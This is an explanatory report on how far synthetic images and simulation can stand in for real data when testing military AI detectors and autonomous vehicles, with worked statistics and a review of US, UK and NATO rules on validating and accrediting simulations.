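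Divergences compare how often something occurs in each set. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum of p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the share of real images in a category and q the share of synthetic ones. If half of the real images but only a tenth of the synthetic ones show night scenes, the divergence is about 0.74. If no synthetic image shows night, the divergence is infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each set with a mixture of both. Both divergences measure only the property being counted. For example, shuffling the pixels within every image would make the tanks unrecognizable but leave the divergence in brightness unchanged.

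Zenith and colleagues examined how well such measures predict the mAP of a detector trained on the synthetic images. Several correlated only moderately with it, including how easily a network could tell real from synthetic images. A weighted combination reached a correlation of 0.87. The strongest single component came from training a small detector on the synthetic images for ten rounds and then testing it on labelled real images, so it was itself a shorter version of the real test. *SADGE* (Bartkowiak, Kotrys and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that needs no such training. But both approaches aim to predict how useful images are for training, and images that are good for training can still make a misleading test.

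### Separate clusters in a detector that works

The British team also examined how one of its models, trained on a mixture that included altered copies of the real targets, represented images. A program called UMAP reduced each image's features to a point on a flat map, placing similar images close together. The training images formed four clusters: real with the object, real without it, synthetic with it and synthetic without it. Among images that the model had not trained on, the synthetic ones still separated by class, but the real ones did not. Thales' *Why Defence AI needs synthetic data you can measure, not just generate* calls clusters split by source "a warning sign for generalisation", because the model may have learned to tell real from synthetic instead of the task.

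TNO's vehicle detector is a counterexample. Heslinga and colleagues made a similar map for the Mask R-CNN trained on renders and 24 photographs per class. The map included all 449 test photographs and 449 images from each set of renders. The photographs were clearly separate from the renders, yet the detector reached an mAP of 0.762 on the photographs.

A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose a network describes each image with two numbers, one for how much the object looks like a tank and one for how grainy the picture is. Photographs and renders form separate clusters because they differ in grain. If the last layer uses only the first number, this separation doesn't affect the network's output. Zenith and colleagues add that, in theory, a complex enough network can separate any real set from any synthetic one.

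Separation between real and simulated images is dangerous when an image's source reveals its class, as in TNO's sonar experiment, where only the training targets were simulated. In the British mixture with 11 real targets and 1,251 real clutter images, more than 99 per cent of the real images showed no target, so the team gave each real target 114 times the normal weight.

In the mixture that the team mapped, though, both sources contained about as many images with the object as without it, so the model gained nothing by telling real images from synthetic ones. Thales attributes its failure to synthetic classes that were too easy to separate. The model may also have memorised the real training targets, which were all altered copies of a few originals. The model trained without synthetic images had a lower PR AUC on real images (0.52 against 0.69), which suggests that the synthetic images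 were not to blame. However, it also had a higher F2 score, so the results do not settle the cause.

It is more useful to check whether such a map separates new real images with the object from those without it, which requires labelled real images. A map that shows whether images are real or synthetic can still help improve a simulator. Reinhardt, Brockman and Blue (2024) compared the features of real images with those of clean synthetic images and of synthetic images degraded by physical models. If adding a particular kind of blur moves the synthetic cluster towards the real one, the simulator was probably missing that blur.

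### Estimating an error from invented records

A synthetic test set can sometimes estimate a model's accuracy better than a small real one. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time and the real test set has ten examples, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 13 points. With a synthetic test set that has thousands of examples but is 5 points too easy, it will typically be off by only about 5.

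van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, tried this with medical and financial records. They trained a generative model on the real test set, had it produce more records of small groups, and tested finished models on those. A much larger set of real records, which the generator never received, supplied the true accuracy. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the average error of the estimates fell from 20.3 points with the real test data to 11.9 with synthetic data.

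They also estimated how well seven models trained on American cancer patients would do on British ones. They adjusted the synthetic patients to match a few known characteristics of the British group, such as age. The estimated accuracy was off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.258 when they used the American test data, and the synthetic test ranked the models correctly.

These impressive results concern tables with columns for age and diagnosis, and a generator of tank pictures can go wrong in far more ways. van Breugel and colleagues also warn that the method may fail with only a handful of real samples, which is the usual military situation. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) reports that tests overestimate real performance when the same generator makes both the training and the test data, and that using a test set from a separately trained generator reduces the problem.

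*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error is theoretically and practically doable* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) expresses mathematically how the gap between real and synthetic error rates depends on the generator. With unlimited data, the two rates differ by at most a distance that reflects how differently the model performs on similar real and synthetic samples. If that distance is 0.1, a synthetic error rate of 5 per cent is compatible with any real rate up to 15 per cent. Measuring the distance also requires labelled real data.

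### Simulated streets as a substitute test

TNO made the most direct comparison for object detectors. *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, 2024) used traffic scenes because real and simulated versions were available or easy to make. It used a small and a large version of the detector YOLOv8, both trained on a public photo collection, so neither had learned features specific to the simulators.

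Five scenes came from KITTI, a set of videos filmed from a car in Karlsruhe. Other researchers had already copied these scenes frame by frame in the game engine Unity. For the other four, TNO filmed an intersection in Eindhoven in different light and weather, labelled 60 frames for each condition, and rebuilt the intersection in Unity from aerial images and public building models. A program then scattered cars and trucks along the lanes to make 1,000 simulated frames per condition. The scores are average precision with an overlap threshold of 0.25.

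| Scene | Small, real | Small, simulated | Large, real | Large, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded town | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Town road and intersection | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Busy intersection | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Motorway | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Eindhoven, day | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Eindhoven, day, rain | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
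| Eindhoven, night | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Eindhoven, night, rain | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The large detector did better in all nine scenes, in both the simulated and the real tests. This agreement is encouraging, but the result was easy to predict, since most engineers would have guessed that the large version of the same detector was better. Comparing two detectors of similar quality would be a more useful test.

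The simulated tests were less reliable as estimates of the score itself. They were off by about 0.06 on average for the copied KITTI scenes and 0.13 for Eindhoven, with a worst case of 0.28 for the small detector at night. The Eindhoven method is closer to what a military laboratory would have to do, because a laboratory has no footage of a future battle to copy frame by frame.

The simulation was also wrong about which condition hurt the detectors most. In the simulated Eindhoven, both detectors scored much lower in the dark, and rain made little difference. In the real videos, darkness alone lowered their scores by only 0.03, while rain at night lowered the large detector's score by 0.18. There was only one real video for each condition, so something else about that rainy evening may have contributed. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude from this study that simulated environments can reproduce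 many of the trends in real tests, which is fair for KITTI but somewhat overstated for Eindhoven.

Some of the disagreement comes from the real test data. People labelled 2,898 vehicles in the crowded town scene, while the simulator labelled 5,327, many of them almost hidden behind others. In the real set, when a detector found a partly hidden car that nobody had labelled, the scoring program counted a false alarm. In the simulated set, it counted a miss when the detector overlooked a car that a person could hardly see. A laboratory should therefore check that both sets follow the same labelling rules before attributing the disagreement to the simulator.

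TNO also used significance tests, which check whether a difference is too large to be due to chance. The differences were significant in every Eindhoven condition, including the one between the large detector's 0.61 and 0.59 on the rainy night. With enough frames, even a trivial difference becomes significant, so a tester would do better to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable.

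The researchers also looked for a way to validate the simulation without labels. They compared how the detectors' confidence changed with a vehicle's distance from the camera, a pattern measurable in unlabelled video. The patterns usually differed between real and simulated scenes, even in some where the scores were close. Fokkinga and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a method that works without real data.

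### Changing one condition at a time

In a simulator, an engineer can change one condition and keep the rest of the scene the same. This is hard to do with real videos, because a night video differs from a day video in its traffic, headlights and reflections as well as in brightness. An engineer can, for example, render the same 200 scenes with and without fog. If the detector finds 180 of the vehicles in clear air and 140 in fog, the simulated fog caused the difference. Hofmeijer and colleagues recommend such controlled tests for tracing a loss of performance to its cause, and note that researchers have explored synthetic data much less for testing than for training.

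But two conditions together can lower a detector's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the real Eindhoven videos, rain by day did not lower the large detector's score, and darkness alone lowered it by 0.03. Adding these effects predicts a score of about 0.76 on a rainy night, but the actual score was 0.61. Reflections of headlights and street lamps on wet roads may explain the difference. Testing pairs of conditions would reveal this kind of problem if the simulator reproduced it. Ten conditions that are either present or absent form only 45 pairs, which is few enough to simulate, though too many to film.

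### Finding a failure and ruling one out

Finding a failure in simulation requires less fidelity than showing that there is none. If a detector misses simulated tanks in fog, a team can test the detector on a real tank in real fog. The simulated fog only has to be roughly right, because if it produced a false failure, the team loses only the time spent on that test.

To show that a detector has no serious weakness, a simulator would have to include everything that could cause one and reproduce it well enough. For example, the simulated gravel runs of the NATURE driving software did not include the heading errors at startup.

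Fokkinga and colleagues therefore think simulation is more promising for deciding where to collect real data and for stress tests, in which engineers increase blur, darkness or rain until the detector fails. Hofmeijer and colleagues add situations that real test sets seldom contain, such as rare or mostly hidden vehicles. In medicine, researchers have edited images with diffusion models to find out when a diagnostic model fails.

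Even using simulation to choose filming conditions requires some fidelity. A camera team guided by the simulated Eindhoven would have gone out on dry nights, when the real problem was rain at night. A laboratory with ten nights of filming should keep a few of them for conditions in which the detector did well in simulation.

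## What simulated test coverage can prove about behaviour in the field

Suppose a company reports that an uncrewed supply vehicle completed 100,000 simulated missions without failure. An army can conclude that the vehicle will work in the field only if those missions included enough of the conditions that matter. The vehicle must also fail in simulation wherever it would fail in reality, and neither the vehicle nor the conditions it operates in can change much between testing and use in war.

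### Ten factors and almost ten million combinations

Testers usually begin with coverage. Suppose that the company lists ten factors, such as soil moisture, slope, fog, grass height and payload, and divides each into five levels. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

At 20 field runs a day, trying each combination once would take more than 1,300 years. A thousand computers could simulate them all in a week if each run took a minute, so simulation makes full coverage of this list possible. But fifteen factors would give 30 billion combinations, which would take the same computers 58 years. Five levels are also crude, since the vehicle may fail in fog between levels three and four. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), a policy analysis of how the Pentagon buys software, calls exhaustive testing of AI infeasible because its behaviour may vary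 with inputs and operating conditions.

Most faults probably don't need ten conditions to coincide, so pairwise testing requires only that every pair of levels from two different factors appear together in at least one run. With ten factors, each run covers 45 such pairs.

| What at least one run must contain | Number to cover | Fewest runs possible in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Every level of each factor | 50 | 5 |
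| Every pair of levels | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every trio of levels | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

In practice, covering all the pairs takes about 40 or 50 runs, because some pairs inevitably appear in more than one run. *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), a US Department of Defense manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems, lists combinatorial testing, which includes pairwise testing, among its examples of suitable methods.

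Such a small set of runs can easily miss a fault. If the vehicle gets stuck only when the soil is at its wettest, the slope at its steepest and the load at its heaviest, only one in 125 combinations includes all three, and 45 pairwise runs would have roughly a 70 per cent chance of missing it. Even runs that include the right conditions can miss a fault, because a learned component may pass one run and fail another under nominally identical conditions. If the vehicle fails in 5 per cent of runs on wet soil in fog, a single run under those conditions has a 95 per cent chance of showing no failure.

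A program can also search for failures. It scores each run by how close the vehicle came to failing, for example by its smallest distance from a tree. It then slightly changes the conditions of the worst runs, simulates them again and keeps the changes that shrink the distance. This finds failures much faster than random testing, but the share of searched runs that fail is not the failure rate in use. If 400 of 1,000 searched runs fail, all of them in dense fog on steep wet slopes, and such conditions occur in one mission in 10,000, failures in those conditions add at most 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate in use. A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because it may have got stuck among harmless conditions.

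Combination coverage does not account for factors that the simulator leaves out, such as the heading error in the American gravel-road tests. A team could have simulated every combination of its ten factors and reported 100 per cent coverage. If it had then learned of the heading error and added it as an eleventh factor with five levels, the same runs would have covered only 20 per cent of the combinations.

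### What 100,000 clean runs establish

Coverage doesn't give a failure rate either. To estimate one, the team has to draw conditions at random, each as often as it would occur in use, and count the failures. If the vehicle fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean series would happen only one time in 20:

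(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100,000 runs and no failures, the bound is 0.003 per cent, or about one failure in 33,000 missions. This is a 95 per cent upper bound because a vehicle with a higher failure rate would get through that many runs without failing less than 5 per cent of the time.

The runs have to be independent. Suppose the company simulated 1,000 different missions 100 times each and changed only the sensor noise between repetitions. If the terrain largely determines whether the vehicle gets stuck, the company has closer to 1,000 independent runs than 100,000, and the bound rises to about 0.3 per cent. The software must also stay the same throughout. If the company fixes each failure and repeats the same runs until none fails, it has fitted the software to those runs and needs new ones to calculate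 a bound.

Even with independent runs and unchanged software, 0.003 per cent is a bound on failures in the simulator.

### Matching simulated runs with field runs

To say anything about the field, the team needs to know how often the simulator gives the wrong result. It can drive the real vehicle, recreate the conditions of each drive in the simulator and note whether the vehicle passed or failed in each. Let d be the rate at which such pairs disagree. Whenever the real vehicle fails, either the simulated one fails too or the pair disagrees, so

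field failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

Suppose that the team runs 300 pairs and the vehicle passes every time in both. The same rule then puts the upper bound on d at 3/300, or 1 per cent, and the sum is

0.003% + 1% = 1.003%

But the 300 clean field runs alone give a bound of 1 per cent. Adding the 100,000 simulated runs loosens it slightly, to about 1.2 per cent, because both bounds must now hold at once for their sum to keep 95 per cent confidence.

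A million more simulated runs would barely lower the bound, because nearly all of it is now d, which only field runs can reduce. Bringing the bound near 0.01 per cent this way would take 30,000 pairs, and the 30,000 field runs in those pairs, if clean, would be enough to establish that bound without a simulator.

In the gravel-road tests, the real vehicle failed in 12 of 200 runs and the simulated one in none. Any pairing of the real and simulated runs gives 12 pairs that disagree, so the estimate of d is 6 per cent, with an upper bound of almost 10 per cent. This is a poor result, even though the simulator had matched the vehicle's speed and path quite well.

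The team can learn more from each pair by comparing measured quantities instead of passes and failures, as AVT-341 planned to do with its metrics for position and speed. If the simulated vehicle never came within 3 metres of a tree, and the real and simulated paths never differed by more than 30 centimetres in 300 pairs, a collision would require an error at least ten times as large as any the team has seen. An engineer could reasonably put the collision rate well below 1 per cent, provided that large errors follow the same pattern as small ones, only more rarely. A heading error at startup doesn't follow that pattern, because it is absent on most days and very large on a few.

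### Using simulation to save field trials

Simulation is much more useful for estimating an average, such as how long the vehicle takes to cross a pit of soft soil. The team can use the simulated time as a control variate, a quantity that it knows well and that rises and falls with the one it wants to measure.

It drives across real pits 20 times and simulates each of those crossings. It also simulates a very large number of crossings over the whole range of soil and load that the vehicle will meet. Then it calculates

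estimate = field average − b × (average of matched simulations − average of all simulations)

where b is the number of seconds by which the field time typically changes when the simulated time changes by one second.

In an invented example, the field crossings take 50 seconds on average, their simulated counterparts 46 seconds, and all simulated crossings together 43 seconds. The 20 trials evidently took place on harder ground than usual, which cost about three seconds. If b is 1, the estimate is

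50 − 1 × (46 − 43) = 47 seconds

The simulated vehicle is four seconds too fast, but this constant error cancels out when the team subtracts one simulated average from the other. The simulator only has to respond to changes in soil and load roughly as the real vehicle does.

How much the team gains depends on r, the correlation between the field times and the matched simulated times. With enough simulated runs and the best value of b, the method multiplies the variance of the estimate by

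1 − r²

The number of field trials needed for a given precision shrinks by the same factor.

| Correlation r | Field trials needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the number of trials needed about fivefold, while a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only a quarter. If crossing times vary with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the average of 20 trials alone has a standard error of 2.2 seconds. Adding a simulator with a correlation of 0.9 reduces this to about 1 second, which is what 105 trials would give without the simulator. The team loses a little of this gain because it must estimate b from the same 20 trials.

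TNO's street scenes give a rough idea of how closely simulated scores match real ones for object detectors. Across the nine scenes, the correlation between the two is about 0.73 for the small detector and 0.79 for the large one. If the same held for other scenes, simulation could replace between half and two thirds of the filming, but nine scenes are a very small sample.

Control variates help little in estimating how often rare failures happen. If the simulated vehicle never fails, its results never vary, so they can't correlate with the real vehicle's. If both vehicles fail in 5 per cent of missions, a correlation of 0.9 requires the simulated vehicle to fail in about nine of every ten missions in which the real one fails. Few simulators could predict individual failures in mud or tall grass that well. An army can therefore use simulation to measure a vehicle's usual performance more cheaply,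 but it will save much less when it wants to prove that the vehicle rarely fails.

### When conditions change after the test

These calculations treat the field trials as a random sample of later use, which they rarely are. Trials take place at particular test ranges, when the weather is suitable and the safety officer agrees. If the field trials in all 300 pairs took place on dry ground in September, the bound of 1 per cent applies only to those conditions, and the simulator may disagree with reality far more often in November.

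The field bound and the correlation also apply only to the vehicle as tested, so the company cannot carry them over after it retrains the perception software or fits another camera. Repeating 100,000 simulated runs overnight is easy, but repeating 300 drives may take months. The problem is worse for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks in a headquarters. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists testing assumptions that such agents challenge, including repeatable behaviour, inputs that testers can specify and evidence that stays current.

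A failure rate assumes that conditions arise by chance, but an opponent can choose them. Suppose the vehicle fails in 0.01 per cent of the situations that arise by chance. That rate could approach 100 per cent once an opponent has learned how to create one of the situations in which it fails, perhaps by hanging a particular net between two trees. Further random runs don't address this problem. The search programs described above and people whose job is to defeat the vehicle are better suited to it, because they look for weaknesses as an enemy would.

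*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, raises the same concern. It contrasts benign test conditions with an adversary who is trying to break the component, and warns that operational conditions can also differ from those of field tests. The concern therefore also applies to range trials, where colleagues play the enemy.

### Evidence for rare, dangerous and secret conditions

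For some conditions, simulation is the only source of evidence. If a condition occurs in one mission in 1,000, 300 random field runs have only a 26 per cent chance of including it. A team can simulate it a thousand times in an afternoon. Some conditions are too dangerous to create, such as a loaded vehicle losing its lidar while driving towards a group of soldiers. Others are secret, such as the effect of a country's own wartime jammers, which a team can model in a closed laboratory.

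The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) lists examples of critical uses for simulation, including representing enemy equipment that testers don't have, scenarios too large or unsafe to stage, and forces that are unavailable.

Sceptics can reply that these are also the conditions in which nobody can check the simulator, so a figure such as 0.003 per cent can seem more accurate than the evidence supports. The company that sells the vehicle may also have built the simulator. According to the white paper on software-defined defence, existing safety certification was designed for deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input.

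The two sides disagree partly about what the simulated result is for. As with detectors in simulated fog, a failure under simulated jamming is worth investigating even if the jammer model is doubtful. The sceptics are right that 100,000 simulated successes do not prove a low failure rate. But it would be a mistake to leave jamming untested for that reason, especially since a range trial without jamming provides even less information about its effects.

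A team can often usefully check parts of a simulator separately, for example by measuring how the vehicle's radio behaves in a shielded room and how its wheels behave in mud. But the chance that at least one part is inaccurate grows with the number of parts. If a simulator has ten parts with independent errors, and each is accurate enough in 99 runs out of 100, all ten are accurate enough together in only about 90. Parts that work individually can also exchange the wrong data. Older guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, therefore gives validating the complete simulation priority over validating every component.

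### Validating a simulator for one intended use

Validation is always for a particular use, so an army could reasonably use the simulator from the gravel-road tests to estimate travel times on gravel, but not to certify that the vehicle stays out of ditches.

A NATO task group, MSG-073, developed a general procedure for such judgements, the Generic Methodology for Verification and Validation (GM-VV). The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published it as a set of guides in 2012 and 2013. A team starts with the decision the simulation has to support and derives the criteria the simulation must meet. It collects evidence on each criterion, then uses that evidence to justify a recommendation to accept or reject the simulation for that use. The evidence can include field measurements, expert opinion and comparisons with other simulators. GM-VV doesn't prescribe a number of field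 runs or a maximum for d, and the amount of evidence required depends on the risk of a wrong decision.

The American manual on validating simulations is much more specific and covers simulations whose results replace live data that an operational or live-fire test requires. An operational test checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and a live-fire test examines how well it survives attack or destroys its targets. The simulation needs accreditation, an official decision to accept it for a particular use. For operational tests, the operational test agency makes this decision, which covers only the intended evaluation in the intended range of conditions.

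Several of the manual's requirements address the weak steps in the argument from simulation to field. The plan must name the quantities testers will compare between simulated and live runs. It must also describe any factors the team has left out or held constant that could significantly change the results. This second requirement can't expose a factor nobody has thought of, like the heading error, but it makes it harder to hide a known omission behind a high coverage figure.

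Teams also must not validate a simulation with the data they used to build, fit or train it. The researchers on the gravel road had fitted the simulated throttle to the real vehicle, so under this rule they would need separate runs to validate the simulated speed.

The US Department of Defense distinguishes random error, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic error, which stays the same however many are taken. Validation reports must estimate both. In the supply-vehicle example, the company would have to report the uncertainty about the simulator along with its figure of 0.003 per cent. Testers must also decide beforehand how many live and simulated runs they need, normally with a statistical calculation.

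Where live data are missing, the manual allows testers to use other information, such as expert review, comparison with a more detailed model, or a sensitivity analysis, which shows how strongly the results depend on each input. Testers may validate a simulation in parts if they also validate the connections between them. They may sometimes use a physical law to extend live results to untested conditions if they understand the limits and quantify the uncertainty. For example, they could calculate how much a radio signal weakens over a distance longer than the test range. No comparable law describes what an enemy commander will do. According to the manual, a lack of live data may in some cases prevent accreditation.

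These rules leave room for judgement. The director of operational testing can grant a programme a waiver to use a simulation without prior accreditation, and the accreditation plan defines "acceptable uncertainty" for the intended use. The rules appear to be current, since the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), which has entries up to April 2026, still lists the parent instruction of December 2024. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) gives further advice.

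### What rules for military AI accept

NATO's published strategies for AI testing set no threshold for simulated evidence. Under the reliability principle that NATO adopted in 2021, each AI application needs well-defined use cases, and its developers must test it within those cases throughout its life. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO set out to create the key elements of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, using test centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups. The strategy calls for facilities that can test AI under varied technical and operational conditions, and for a baseline of recommended practices, which could eventually include rules on simulation. In its digital strategy of January 2026, NATO says it wants to use synthetic environments for research, collective training, wargaming and mission rehearsal,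 but it doesn't list test evidence among their purposes.

The European Defence Agency (2025), which supports military cooperation in the European Union, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence. The paper reviews existing regulations and standards and includes a chapter on testing and evaluation over a system's engineering life. An annex describes toolkits and methods for developing and validating AI, including a commercial Ansys simulation package for autonomous systems. The white paper can guide national ministries but can't oblige them to accept or reject a simulated test.

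The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), a binding directive for the ministry's AI projects, allows synthetic data to supplement or replace real data. Under the directive, developers should validate synthetic data from the AI's perspective, because an AI may respond to features that a person would ignore. The directive sets no maximum share of synthetic data and no minimum number of field trials.

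Under the directive, projects "must" show that the AI works throughout its intended operating conditions, including at their boundaries and in realistic unusual cases, and that it behaves safely outside them. If they demonstrate performance in an environment other than the final system, they must analyse, understand and mitigate the differences. That clause would apply to a company that had tested its vehicle only in a simulator, and it is the closest British equivalent to measuring d. The directive says only that projects "should" provide coverage metrics and validation of synthetic data, so a project with a weak simulator has more freedom than it would under the American manual.

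In the directive's cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence describes it as in many ways an ideal end state, since many of the supporting tools are still in development. A project that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how it will comply. The ministry also promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the November 2024 version was due for review by November 2026. *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, reports that the Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook with checklists and templates. Developers can use these to record a model's performance, risks and limitations, and to collect evidence for the complete system as well as the model.

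The US Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled systems is stricter about who controls the test data. Independent testers must hold a set of examples that developers never receive, including cases unlike those in training. The set may contain real data, synthetic data or both, so the manual doesn't rule out a wholly synthetic set, but testers must clearly identify which data are synthetic. Keeping the examples secret prevents developers from fitting the software to them, but it doesn't protect against faults in a renderer that developers and testers both use.

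For simulations of the complete system, the AI manual refers back to the rules on validation and accreditation. It treats simulation as a complement to live data, to be used by programmes for infrequent and dangerous conditions. It also calls for testers to measure how closely a test set represents the system's operating environment, which is harder than counting how many listed combinations the set contains.

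The American manual for operational tests of AI concentrates on supervised learning, in which software such as a detector learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until suitable test procedures mature, so it does not cover the agents that flew the X-62A, which learned by reinforcement. If an armed service wanted to buy such an agent and replace required live tests with simulated dogfights, the simulator would still need accreditation, but the manual has no procedure for testing the agent itself.
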